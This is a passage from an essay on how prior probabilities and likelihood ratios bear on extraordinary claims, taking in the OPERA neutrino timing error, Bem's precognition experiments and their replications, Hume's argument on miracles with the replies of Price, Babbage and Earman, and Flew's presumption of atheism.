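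LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, provided an independent check. Cosmic rays produce muons, particles that sometimes travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both detectors. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared the times that the two detectors recorded for 306 such events. OPERA's clock had been off from August 2008 to December 2011 by about as much as the neutrinos had seemed to beat light. In June 2012 four experiments, including a corrected OPERA, reported neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011, later updated). The corrected result in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) rests on 15,223 neutrino events, and the original error did not come from measuring too few.

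### Who sets the prior?

All of this takes the starting odds for granted, and the two friends disagree about them. Pigliucci and Boudry would ideally use priors that everyone can check, like the known frequency of a gene in a population, but these rarely exist for claims on the fringes of science, so they fall back on agreement among the relevant experts. Most astronomers think it quite plausible that life has evolved elsewhere, because the universe is so large, but exceedingly improbable that another species has built spacecraft and reached Earth. The discovery of a warp drive, for example, could make such a visit more plausible.

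Ufologists call themselves the relevant experts, and astrologers and acupuncturists could do the same. Pigliucci and Boudry would reply to all three groups that they have yet to persuade other scientists. Pigliucci and Boudry deny that this makes truth depend on who belongs to the scientific community.

The reply is somewhat circular, since ufologists can't help set the prior until scientists accept them, and scientists won't accept them until they have overcome the prior. It works better as an argument about track records. Astronomers predict eclipses years ahead, and anyone can check their predictions. If ufologists could predict where the next craft would land, they would have a claim to expertise regardless of what astronomers thought of them.

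A large number of unexplained sightings is not a good reason to raise the prior probability that aliens have visited. Even committed sceptics accept that investigators can't identify the cause of a small share of reports, at most 10% by Pigliucci and Boudry's estimate. Some reports would contain too little information whether or not aliens had visited, so an unexplained sighting is about equally probable in either case. A thousand such sightings add little evidence if they are unexplained for the same reasons.

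Experts also sometimes disagree, and sometimes they are wrong, like the doctors who rejected a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. Trying several priors then makes more sense than arguing about which is right. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 million is enough whether the claim's prior is one in a thousand or one in a million. A ratio of 10,000 is enough only if the prior is one in a thousand, so in that case the prior needs more discussion.

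How strange a claim feels is a poor guide to how improbable it is. Truzzi thought many scientists ranked paranormal claims in the wrong order, because they found Bigfoot harder to believe in than telepathy. An undiscovered ape would surprise zoologists but would not overturn zoology. Telepathy would force psychologists to rethink much of their subject, and precognition would be even more extraordinary, because it would conflict with what physicists believe about time. Truzzi also knew a prominent critic who took parapsychology more seriously than some reported correlations between the planets and people's lives, apparently because the correlations reminded him of astrology. Truzzi advised measuring a claim against existing theory and ignoring its associations with other claims.

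### Which past cases count?

People often get a prior by asking how similar past claims have turned out. Those past claims are the reference class. A claim belongs to many reference classes, which give different priors, and this is called the reference class problem.

Laplace's rule for predicting from past cases shows how large the difference can be. If an event has happened in all of n trials, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will happen again. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of history, which he counted as 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes day and night. Such a person can rely on all the evidence for the laws of motion as well as the record of past sunrises.

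Suppose that 1,000 attempts at cold fusion, meaning nuclear fusion at around room temperature, have all failed. If the next attempt is the same kind as those, the rule gives it a 1/1,002 chance of success, or about 0.1%. But the inventor has used a new metal in the apparatus. If that makes the attempt a new kind with no past trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1/2.

The geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that a claim should be judged only against a narrow class of similar cases. People had seen countless heavy objects fall before anyone built an aeroplane, but Deming holds that this didn't make the aeroplane an extraordinary claim, because objects such as stones have no wings or engines. He applies the same reasoning to cold fusion, where he says past failures count against a new trial only if every parameter was the same.

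He is right about aeroplanes, but the rule can't be right in general. Every experiment differs from the last one in some respect, if only in the date, so no failure would ever count against anything. Someone who had failed to build a perpetual motion machine a hundred times could paint the wheel green, and the earlier failures would no longer count. A difference matters only if there is a reason to expect it to change the result. Wings hold the machine up by pushing air downwards, but nobody knows of any way for paint to produce energy. Judging whether a difference matters takes some theory of how the thing works, and people who disagree about the theory will go on choosing different classes.

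### Complicated claims and forgotten alternatives

A claim also becomes less probable as it gets more detailed. For example, the claim that aliens visit Earth and erase every trace is less probable than the claim that they visit. Pigliucci and Boudry conclude that complex theories start with a heavier burden of proof because they can be wrong in more ways.

That is certain when one claim is another claim plus an extra detail. It is less clear for rival theories, because people can count a theory's parts in more than one way. Evidence can also quickly make up the difference. In the 1840s astronomers could not account for the orbit of Uranus with the known planets. Adding another planet made the theory more complicated, but it let astronomers predict where the planet would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Pigliucci and Boudry say an extra entity isn't superfluous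 if the theory fails without it.

The hardest number to estimate is often the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. "The claim is false" makes no specific prediction because it covers every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of, and each makes the evidence probable to a different degree. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that considering only the likely alternatives can lead to serious errors.

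They imagine someone who tosses a coin to decide how to fill an urn with 10^15 balls. If the first toss lands heads, every ball but one is marked A. If the first heads comes on the second toss, every ball but one is marked B, and so on through Y. The odd ball in each of these urns is marked Z. If the first heads comes on the twenty-sixth toss, every ball is marked Z. The chance of this is about 1 in 67 million, so it seems safe to ignore.

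Then you draw a ball, and it has a Z. The urn is now almost certainly the one full of Zs, and the chance that it is the A urn has fallen to about 1 in 30 million. Someone who has left out the all-Z urn will still give the A urn a 50% chance, because a Z is equally improbable from each of the urns they considered.

According to Fitelson and Thomason, we can ignore improbable theories only if some theory we have considered makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if we are certain that no unknown theory explains it. Neither condition held for the early neutrinos. Before anyone suspected the cable, the result had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring under the known alternatives. Using that number would have been a mistake, because the list of possible faults was obviously incomplete.

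The same argument can help an unpopular theory, since an astonishing result should make us take seriously some ideas we had dismissed, but it also helps that theory's unpopular rivals. Truzzi noted that even if experimenters ruled out every ordinary explanation for good scores in a guessing game, demonic possession would still be a rival explanation to telepathy.

### Deming's objection

Deming's main complaint is that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people apply the word to anything the majority rejects. His example is a 2007 theory that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Supporters pointed to tiny glass and carbon spheres, iridium and signs of widespread fire in rock layers of the right age. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and warned that taking spectacular stories seriously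 would use up science's credibility. Deming thinks the maxim protects orthodoxy in this way, because critics use it against new ideas while accepted findings that nobody can reproduce get much less scrutiny.

He would call a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it, a definition he finds in the philosopher David Hume. On this view, extraordinary evidence is just a very large amount of ordinary evidence. If people have seen lead fall a million times, for example, it would take a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh them.

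A Bayesian can agree with much of this. There is only one kind of evidence and one rule for using it, whether a claim is ordinary or extraordinary. This provides the definition Deming wanted. A claim is extraordinary to the extent that its prior is low, and evidence is sufficient when its likelihood ratio is high enough to make up for that. But the number of observations is a poor measure of the ratio. OPERA's measurements of 15,000 neutrinos all depended on one faulty cable, and together they were weaker evidence than a single measurement with a working clock. If a piece of lead floated in a well-guarded laboratory, and rival teams could examine it for a month, few people would insist on testing another million pieces.

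The Bayesian reply, however, only moves the vagueness into the prior, and a critic who dislikes a theory can still give it a tiny prior without justifying it. Deming is right that citing the maxim alone often ends a discussion that should have continued. Someone who calls a claim extraordinary should say roughly how improbable it is, which existing knowledge makes it so, and what result would be enough. In the comet case, the critics would have had to say how often layers like these occur without an impact, which geologists can investigate.

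### When a low prior becomes dogmatism

The clearest case is a prior of zero. Someone who starts there will never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Pigliucci and Boudry allow a prior of zero only for logically incoherent claims. They also think a sceptic must set a standard that somebody could meet.

A prior just above zero can have nearly the same effect as a prior of zero. Suppose a sceptic gives precognition odds of one in 10^20, and thinks that any experiment has at least one chance in a million of going wrong in a way that imitates success. No single experiment could then raise the odds above one in 10^14. Four experiments with independent sources of error could still persuade the sceptic, because their combined likelihood ratio could reach 10^24. Whether anyone can justify such low odds is a separate question. Giving them amounts to saying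 that one could make a hundred billion billion judgments as well supported as this one and expect to be wrong once. Physicists had two centuries of excellent evidence for Newton's mechanics before they found that it fails at very high speeds.

Suspecting fraud after an astonishing success isn't dogmatic. In the card experiment, if the chance of cheating was one in a thousand beforehand, twenty correct guesses make it 99.8% likely that the woman is cheating. This suspicion can be tested by moving the cards to another building. If she is cheating, she should start to fail, and if she goes on succeeding, the suspicion should weaken. It therefore avoids Truzzi's objection that critics who presume fraud without evidence make a claim nobody could refute. A critic becomes dogmatic by inventing a new and equally probable way to cheat after every improvement to the experiment, without ever saying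 which experiment would be good enough.

### Feeling the future

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University published *Feeling the Future*, which reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. Bem took familiar psychological effects and ran them backwards, so that the supposed cause came after the response.

In the first experiment, 100 students each guessed 36 times which of two curtains on a computer screen had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position at random only after the student had guessed. Students found the erotic pictures 53.1% of the time and the other pictures 49.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the last two experiments, students saw a list of 48 words, typed out all they could remember, and then practised a random half of the list. They had remembered slightly more of the words they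 later practised. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

The erotic pictures accounted for about 1,560 guesses. If the guesses were independent, a score of 53.1% is at most about 20 times as probable under any fixed success rate as under pure chance. Someone who had given precognition one chance in a million should therefore have raised that estimate to at most about 20 in a million, even if the experiment had no flaws.

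Wagenmakers and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that Bem had partly been exploring the data, such as by trying several kinds of picture, but had analysed the results as if he had planned every test. They also recalculated ten of his tests as likelihood ratios. Only one gave substantial evidence for precognition, with a ratio of about 6. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave only weak evidence. To illustrate how much the prior matters, they used prior odds of one in 10^20 for precognition.

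A significant result can count against precognition because the claim that precognition exists doesn't specify its strength. To calculate a likelihood, Wagenmakers and colleagues had to assign probabilities to possible strengths, and they put half of the probability on effects larger than one standard deviation. Bem's effects averaged about a fifth of that, so this version of the claim predicted them poorly. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson called that choice unrealistic. They put more weight on small effects and got a combined ratio of about 13,700 in favour of precognition.

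Their criticism has some merit, since psychologists rarely find effects as large as a standard deviation. But a ratio of 13,700 would still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to only about 1.4%. The ratio also compares precognition only with pure chance, leaving out possible mistakes in the methods or analysis. Pigliucci and Boudry note that few people suspected Bem of manipulating data, but that subtle errors could explain the results. Many psychologists drew a more uncomfortable conclusion from the fact that Bem had followed the field's normal practices. If those practices could produce evidence for precognition, they could also produce evidence for false claims that nobody thought extraordinary enough to check.

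Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, then repeated the final word-memory experiment at three universities, with 50 people at each, and found no effect. Galak and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran seven versions of the memory experiments with 3,289 people and also found none. Bem and three co-authors later combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a small average effect, with a likelihood ratio of about five billion. That ratio would convince almost anyone if chance were the only alternative. But researchers may be less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, and they can analyse their data in several ways until one shows an effect. If there is even one chance in a hundred that these practices would produce an average like this one, the ratio is at most 100.

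The Transparent Psi Project aimed to make those errors much less likely. Kekecs and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science by increasing the credibility of research reports*. Believers and sceptics designed the study together and fixed the analysis in advance. Ten laboratories repeated Bem's first experiment with more than 2,000 people. Their software sent each result straight to a public record, so nobody could drop a session unnoticed. Outside auditors also checked the work.

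The participants made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and got 49.89% right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.4% to 50.4%, well below Bem's 53.1%. At face value, the result is more than 10^30 times as probable under pure chance as under Bem's rate. That ratio is too large to believe, because the probability of a software fault is far greater than one in 10^30. A much weaker power could have gone undetected. The data favor chance over a true rate of 50.1% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and distinguishing the two would take millions of guesses.

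## Can testimony establish a miracle?

The pilot and passengers who reported a silver spacecraft can offer only their testimony. Most religious miracles also rest on testimony, and nobody can repeat them in a laboratory with better controls. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that such testimony hardly ever deserves belief. He hoped that his chapter "Of Miracles" would be "an everlasting check to all kinds of superstitious delusion". Hume later recalled thinking of the argument in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle in the local convent. The Jesuit objected that the argument would count equally against the Gospels, and Hume politely accepted that as an answer.

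### Hume's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and all evidence about matters of fact comes from experience.
2. We trust testimony because we have found that reports usually match the facts. How far to trust it depends on how many witnesses there are, what they are like and whether they agree.
3. A miracle violates a law of nature, and uniform experience supports the laws of nature. Experience therefore counts as strongly against a miracle as it can against anything.
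4. Someone who hears of a miracle has to weigh the experience that supports the testimony against the experience that supports the law.

Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If a man says he saw a dead person come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the man is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. He then rejects whichever would be "the greater miracle".

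One way to make this maxim precise is to compare the two ways in which the report could have arisen. Let M be the claim that the miracle happened, and T the witness's report of it. Either the miracle happened and the witness reported it, or it didn't happen and the witness reported it anyway. The report makes the miracle more probable than not if

P(M) × P(T given M) > P(not-M) × P(T given not-M).

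For a miracle, P(not-M) is almost 1, and P(T given M) can't be more than 1. So for the testimony to establish the miracle, the probability of getting this report without a miracle must be lower, roughly, than the miracle's probability before the report. If a miracle had one chance in a billion, and there was one chance in a million that the witness would tell this story if nothing had happened, then the miracle's probability after the testimony is at most about one in a thousand. Error and fraud set the same limit on the card experiment.

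### What Hume thought of actual witnesses

The inequality allows for testimony that is good enough, and Hume gave an example. He thought philosophers should accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it had and travellers brought back the same tradition from every country.

In the second part of his chapter, Hume also claims that history contains no miracle attested by enough people of undoubted good sense, learning and honesty. He argues that people enjoy surprise and wonder, that believers may lie for a holy cause, and that miracle stories come mainly from "ignorant and barbarous nations". Someone could accept the maxim and still think that Hume was wrong about the witnesses.

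Hume didn't always separate the claim that witnesses to miracles are unreliable from the claim that testimony can never be enough. The philosopher of science John Earman makes this complaint in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), and calls the first claim a platitude. Hume imagined historians agreeing that Queen Elizabeth had died, come back after a month and ruled for three more years. He would conclude that she had faked her death, even if her doctors, the court and parliament all vouched for the death. If anyone used the story to support a new religion, he would reject it without investigating. In early editions, he wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability". In 1768 he changed this to "has ever amounted to", which is a claim about the historical record. But he barely examined that record, and never discussed the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus,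 which was central to the British debate.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, answered Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He pointed out that we constantly believe very improbable things, such as the result of a lottery, on ordinary testimony. Hume wrote to him that this was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

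Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that names the right winner 99% of the time reports that ticket 618,204 has won. The ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the newspaper had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, so a mistake seems far less miraculous than a win. If applying Hume's maxim means comparing those two probabilities, we would have to reject this report and a report of any other winner.

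But 1% is the chance that the newspaper makes some mistake, when what matters is the chance that it makes this one. A mistaken report could have named any of the 999,999 losing tickets. The two ways in which the report could have arisen therefore have these probabilities:

- 618,204 won and the newspaper said so: 1/1,000,000 × 0.99 = 0.00000099.
- Another ticket won and the newspaper wrongly named 618,204: 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/999,999 = 0.00000001.

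The first is 99 times as probable as the second, so we should be 99% sure that 618,204 won. The report's likelihood ratio is about 99 million, which outweighs the low prior.

Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives a real example. In 1967 BBC radio announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if one such announcement in twenty contained a mistake, listeners were right to believe it, because a mistaken announcer would have been very unlikely to come up with that particular horse and accident.

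### Are miracle reports like lottery results?

Price drew too general a lesson from this. He thought that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of anything he reports, however improbable it was beforehand. One of his examples was drawing a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. The chance that someone draws the black ball and the witness says so is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that someone draws a white ball and the witness calls it black is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. If the witness reports a black ball, the odds are therefore 11 to 1 against it. Earman, who takes Price's side on most points, agrees that Price was wrong here. The lottery is different because mistakes are spread over 999,999 numbers, while a witness who gets the colour of a white ball wrong can only call it black.

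Mistaken lottery reports can also cluster on one ticket. Suppose the clerk who sends the result to the newspaper is a friend of the man with ticket 618,204, and half of all false reports name that ticket. The chance of a false report naming it rises to about 0.005, while the chance of a true one is still 0.00000099. Although the newspaper is still right 99% of the time, a report that this ticket won now has only about one chance in 5,000 of being true.

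Price understood that a witness's motives can make testimony less reliable. He said we would believe a report that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but hesitate if it was number 1, although both are equally likely. If a group of friends had bet on a number, they would doubt a man who knew of the bet and told them it had been drawn, but they would believe a stranger who did not, because he would have no reason to name that number unless he had heard it was drawn.

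Miracle reports mostly resemble the report from the clerk's friend. People who invent or imagine a sign from heaven tend to report healings, visions and returns from the dead, often in favour of their own religion, rather than choosing at random among all the strange things that could happen. Honest mistakes also tend to go in one direction. Millican notes that a person looking across a foggy Scottish loch may be much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than a monster for a log.

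A defender of miracles could answer that the reports contain many details, such as a name, a village and the number of days in the tomb, and that a liar would have been unlikely to hit on exactly these. But a true report of a different miracle would have had different details, so they are about as improbable whether the story is true or false, and they cancel out. The ticket number in the lottery report cancels in the same way. Because some ticket was certain to win, this leaves only the newspaper's 99% chance of being right to compare with its 1% chance of being wrong. We can't assume that some miracle was certain to happen, so the improbability of any miracle happening still counts against the reports.

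Earman thinks the answer varies from case to case, and some witnesses deserve more trust than believers in general. He imagines witnesses who believe faith shouldn't depend on miracles and want to keep false ones out of the record. They would have a motive to doubt what they saw, so their reports would have a higher likelihood ratio.

### Babbage's witnesses

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, thought that enough witnesses could outweigh any improbability. In his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (second edition, 1838), he supposed that each witness is right 99 times in 100 and that the witnesses are independent, meaning that if the miracle didn't happen, one witness's false report makes another's no more likely. Two witnesses would then both be wrong one time in 10,000, and six would all be wrong one time in a trillion. On Hume's principles, Babbage put the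 chance that a dead man had come back to life at one in 200 billion, which is higher than the chance that all six witnesses are wrong.

Each witness is 99 times as likely to report the miracle if it happened as if it didn't, so the combined likelihood ratio for n witnesses is 99^n. Dividing that ratio by 200 billion gives the odds that the miracle happened.

| Witnesses who agree | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the miracle |
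|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | about 4.5% |
| 6 | 941 billion | about 82% |
| 7 | 93 trillion | about 99.8% |

Babbage also considered a much stricter reading of Hume, on which the probability that the testimony is false, after all the witnesses have been heard, must be as low as the probability of the miracle was beforehand. If that initial probability is one in a trillion, this requires 25 witnesses who each tell one falsehood for every ten truths, or 13 who each tell one for every hundred.

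Earman shows that the witnesses needn't even be right more often than wrong. They only have to be more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each would report it 80% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Each report would have a likelihood ratio of only 4/3, but if 91 witnesses all reported the miracle, their testimony would overcome odds of 200 billion to one against it.

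These calculations assume that we have heard from everyone who was there. If 600 people were present and each had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a miracle, we should expect about six false reports if no miracle happened. Six reports would then be no evidence for a miracle, and the silence of the other 594 would be strong evidence against it.

### When the witnesses aren't independent

Suppose there is one chance in a million that something would make all the witnesses report the miracle when it hadn't happened. They might have agreed on a story, heard the same rumour or watched the same conjuror. Their combined likelihood ratio can't be more than a million, however many witnesses there are, so the probability of Babbage's miracle can't rise above about one in 200,000. A shared blind spot limits the evidence from repeated failed searches in the same way.

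Earman himself uses this point to explain why he doesn't believe in alien abductions, although a great many Americans say that aliens have abducted them. These people draw similar pictures of their captors and describe similar medical examinations, which he takes as evidence that television and other media have influenced them. He says that he still wouldn't believe them if hundreds of millions of people made the same claim, but that a piece of a flying saucer would sway him. He also thinks that faith-healing meetings can produce a collective hysteria in which people are no more likely to report a healing that happened than one that didn't. In that case, even independent witnesses would add no support for the claim that a healing happened.

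Earman sees no obstacle in principle to finding independent witnesses of a miracle. Millican replies that we must also know the witnesses are independent, and that when members of one religion report a miracle in its favour, suspecting a common influence will almost always be more reasonable. He also finds it odd to talk of arranging for independence, since no one could set up the experiment and then wait for a miracle. The philosopher Arif Ahmed goes further in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), arguing that even witnesses who haven't colluded lack the kind of independence that would threaten Hume's argument.

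Witnesses who have never spoken to one another can still make the same mistake. A hundred strangers at a magic show can all think they saw a woman sawn in half. Because shared errors limit how much additional witnesses can add, a defender of miracles would need witnesses who differed in what they expected, what they wanted and how they observed the event. Testimony from a hostile official who examined the body and a traveller who had never heard of the prophet would be stronger evidence than testimony from another thousand disciples.

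### Earman against Hume, and Millican's defence

Earman isn't defending Christianity, but one of his charges is that Hume's argument is dogmatic. If uniform experience makes a law of nature certain, a miracle has a prior probability of zero, and no testimony could change that. Scientists don't reason this way. Physicists have observed an enormous number of protons and never seen one decay, but they still spend money on experiments to look for it. Critics have also emphasized Hume's own example of an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice because he had never seen water freeze. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, and added that frost was only extraordinary to the prince, not miraculous.

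Millican answers that Hume can't have meant a prior of zero, because Hume wrote in a 1761 letter that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Earman, who also quotes the letter, replies that a miracle is then only a very improbable event, different in degree from the marvels that testimony can establish. Millican seems right about what Hume meant, but Earman's reply still matters, because without a prior of zero Hume has no argument that testimony can never establish a miracle.

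Earman also says that the maxim is trivial. On his reading, it means only that testimony doesn't make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. Hume's contemporary George Campbell had called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

Millican thinks Hume was comparing how often this kind of testimony is false with how rare this kind of event is, and that people can estimate the two separately. Let f be the chance that the testimony is false, whatever it reports, and m the prior probability of the miracle. A true report of the miracle then has a probability of m × (1 − f), and a false one (1 − m) × f. The first is larger exactly when f is less than m, which is Hume's maxim. The maxim isn't trivial, because people often forget m, as when they assume a positive test for a rare disease means they are probably ill.

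The rule works for a test with two possible results, but Price's lottery refutes it as a general rule, as Millican (2024) admits in *Weighing Up Hume's “Of Miracles”*. On his account, the size of the error depends on how many wrong results are possible. If mistakes are spread evenly, Hume's rule is off by a factor of three for a draw with four possible results and by a factor of 999 for a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Millican would replace f with the chance that people would report this particular miracle if it hadn't happened, which turns the maxim into the inequality between the probability of getting a true report and that of getting a false one.

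That version is correct, but it doesn't settle the question as quickly as Hume wanted, because using it requires finding out how often people report miracles that didn't happen. Earman wants the same kind of work, and admires Larry Kusche, who checked the supposed mysteries of the Bermuda Triangle one at a time. One ship said to have vanished there had in fact sunk in a storm, within sight of another ship.

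### Craig's objection to Sagan's maxim

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig uses Price's point against the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which he calls "demonstrably false". Craig (2018), in *Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, describes hearing on the news that someone in South Carolina had won a lottery jackpot of over a billion dollars. The odds against that person winning were about 320 million to one, but an ordinary news report was enough evidence that they had won. He says the deciding factor is how probable the evidence would be if the event had not happened. He thinks that if Jesus had not risen, an empty tomb, appearances after his death and disciples who believed in his resurrection would have been extremely improbable.

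*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 2*, a Secular Frontier blog post replying to an earlier version of this argument, points out that the Bayesian reading of the maxim already includes the probability that Craig says matters. On that reading, even the news report counts as extraordinary evidence, although it seems ordinary.

Craig answers that the maxim is then trivially true, and that sceptics usually mean evidence that is "enormous or unusual". He is right about some sceptics. The philosopher Timothy McGrew makes the related point in *Timothy McGrew on ECREE* (2010) that almost any claim is unprecedented if it is detailed enough. Yet nobody needs unusual evidence to believe, for example, that Aunt Matilda scored 438 at Scrabble on Thursday while drinking mint tea.

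The Bayesian version is still informative, because it specifies how large the likelihood ratio has to be. Craig is right when he says that the evidence must be "much more probable" if the claim is true, but wrong when he says elsewhere that it need only be "more probable". Evidence that was twenty times as probable if the South Carolinian had won would still have left the odds at 16 million to one against. To support his claim about the resurrection, Craig therefore needs a prior and an estimate of how often grief, rumour, error or legend would produce such reports. The lottery can't provide that estimate.

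### What if there is a god?

Most of the calculations so far have based the prior probability of a miracle on how rarely such things happen. A believer can object that this leaves out God, who is supposed to have caused it. Christians agree with Hume that dead people stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, but they think God made an exception for Jesus. Millican accepts that counting other people's deaths doesn't address this. Schmitt argues in *Hume on Miracles* that any account that leaves out supernatural causes seems to beg the question, although doing so needn't be irrational.

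Let G be the claim that there is a god who could perform the miracle. If the event is practically impossible without one, then

P(M) ≈ P(G) × P(M given G).

Believers and sceptics can disagree about how likely God is to exist, and about how likely God, if he exists, was to raise this particular man. Suppose the evidence for a resurrection has a likelihood ratio of a million. A believer who puts the first probability at 90% and the second at one in a thousand starts with a 0.09% probability that the resurrection happened and ends at about 99.9%. A sceptic who puts them at 1% and one in a billion starts at one in 100 billion and ends at one in 100,000.

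In this example, the sceptic's estimate of what a god would do matters more than the doubt about whether there is one. If the sceptic raised the probability that God exists to 90% but changed nothing else, the resurrection would still have less than one chance in a thousand. If the sceptic kept that probability at 1% but agreed that there was one chance in a thousand that God, if he existed, would raise this man, the probability of the resurrection would be about 91%.

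So a believer has to assume more than God's existence. They also need a reason, independent of the report, to expect this miracle for this person. Otherwise they would be counting the same evidence twice. Followers of other prophets can also say that God had a special purpose for theirs. If a thousand people had equally good claims and God would raise only one of them from the dead, each would start with at most one chance in a thousand.

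A sceptic who bases the prior probability of a miracle on how rare miracles ordinarily are has to assume that a god, if there is one, would be no more likely to intervene in this case than in any other. Hume defended this assumption by arguing that we can learn what God does only from experience of the usual course of nature. Millican finds this argument too hasty, because we could recognise a purpose without having seen anyone act on it before. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out a religious message, we could reasonably conclude that somebody had moved them.

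Nothing like this has happened, however, and Millican thinks the lack of well-attested interventions would point to a god who could intervene but doesn't. Believers can answer that God intervenes very rarely and for reasons of his own. But the rarer and less predictable they take miracles to be, the lower the prior probability they must give to the next reported miracle.

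## Does the theist or the atheist owe the argument?

The probability of a miracle depends partly on the probability that a god exists to perform it. Whately would have put the burden of proof on doubters, because Christianity was the prevailing opinion in his England and so had the presumption. In *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), the British philosopher Antony Flew argued instead that a debate about God should start from atheism, and that theists have the burden of proof.

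### Flew's presumption of atheism

Most philosophers use "atheist" for someone who says that there is no God. Flew used it for anyone who isn't a theist, reading the "a" as in "amoral" or "asymmetrical". He called this negative atheism, and called the denial of God positive atheism. His negative atheist is even less committed than an agnostic, because someone who says "I don't know whether God exists" has already accepted that the idea of God makes sense.

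Theists therefore have two jobs. They have to explain what they mean by "God" and show that the idea is coherent, and then give sufficient reason to think that such a being exists. People arguing about the Loch Ness monster can more or less skip the first job, but Flew thought theists couldn't, partly because people use the word "God" in more than one way.

Like Whately, Flew took the presumption of innocence as his model. It settles only who must bring the evidence, so Flew calls such presumptions "procedural and not substantive". A theist who is certain that God exists can therefore accept the presumption of atheism, just as a prosecutor who is certain of a prisoner's guilt can accept the presumption of innocence. Flew also uses "proof" in its courtroom sense, which covers any sufficient reason. George Joseph Smith's conviction for murder didn't show that the court had been wrong to presume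 him innocent. Likewise, a proof that God exists would defeat the presumption of atheism without showing that it was a bad place to start.

Flew even claims Thomas Aquinas as an ally. Before giving his five arguments for God, Aquinas raised the objection that natural causes and human will explain everything we observe, so nobody needs to suppose that God exists. The five arguments are partly an attempt to answer it.

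Flew argues that the debate should start from atheism, not theism. He admits that the maxim placing the burden of proof on whoever affirms a claim won't settle this, since debaters can reword any motion to change which side affirms it. He treats a presumption as a policy, which people should choose to suit their aims. Someone who cared more about punishing the guilty than about sparing the innocent, for example, would sensibly presume guilt. The aim of an inquiry about God is knowledge, and a true belief isn't knowledge unless the believer has good grounds for it. Flew concludes that until somebody produces grounds for believing in God, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism.

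Flew's argument supports less than his title suggests, because the demand for grounds is a burden of having reasons, which applies to everyone who claims to know something. A positive atheist claims to know that there is no God, so the same argument would justify a presumption against positive atheism. As Michael Antony argues in Philosophy Now's *Wheres The Evidence*, atheists who deny that God exists can't avoid the need for evidence by insisting that atheism isn't a belief. Odoj (2014) also questions why Flew asks different things of theists and atheists, and argues in *Is “The Presumption of Atheism” in Fact a Neutral Procedure?* that how much evidence a person needs depends on their circumstances.

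Copan objects in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism* that a lack of good arguments for theism wouldn't show atheism to be true. According to a reply on the secularist website Internet Infidels, Flew never argued for presuming that God doesn't exist. The reply also includes a count of sixteen atheist philosophers who argue that God doesn't exist. Copan's objection is correct about positive atheism, which is the claim that God doesn't exist, but the reply is right that Flew didn't argue for presuming that claim.

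How much a positive atheist has to show depends on which gods they deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), by the philosopher Paul Draper, uses Jeanine Diller's distinction between local atheism, which denies one sort of god, and global atheism, which denies every sort. An argument that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering gives no reason to doubt a god with less power. Draper thinks very few atheists have good reason to be global atheists, because most have considered only one or two ideas of God.

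### Scriven's stronger claim

The philosopher Michael Scriven went beyond a rule of procedure when he claimed in 1966 that "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence". Dare and Kingsbury quote this as an example of philosophers relying too readily on an uneven burden of proof. Scriven put God on a level with Santa Claus. According to Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion*, he also ruled out agnosticism because, in his view, there isn't even slight evidence for a supernatural being.

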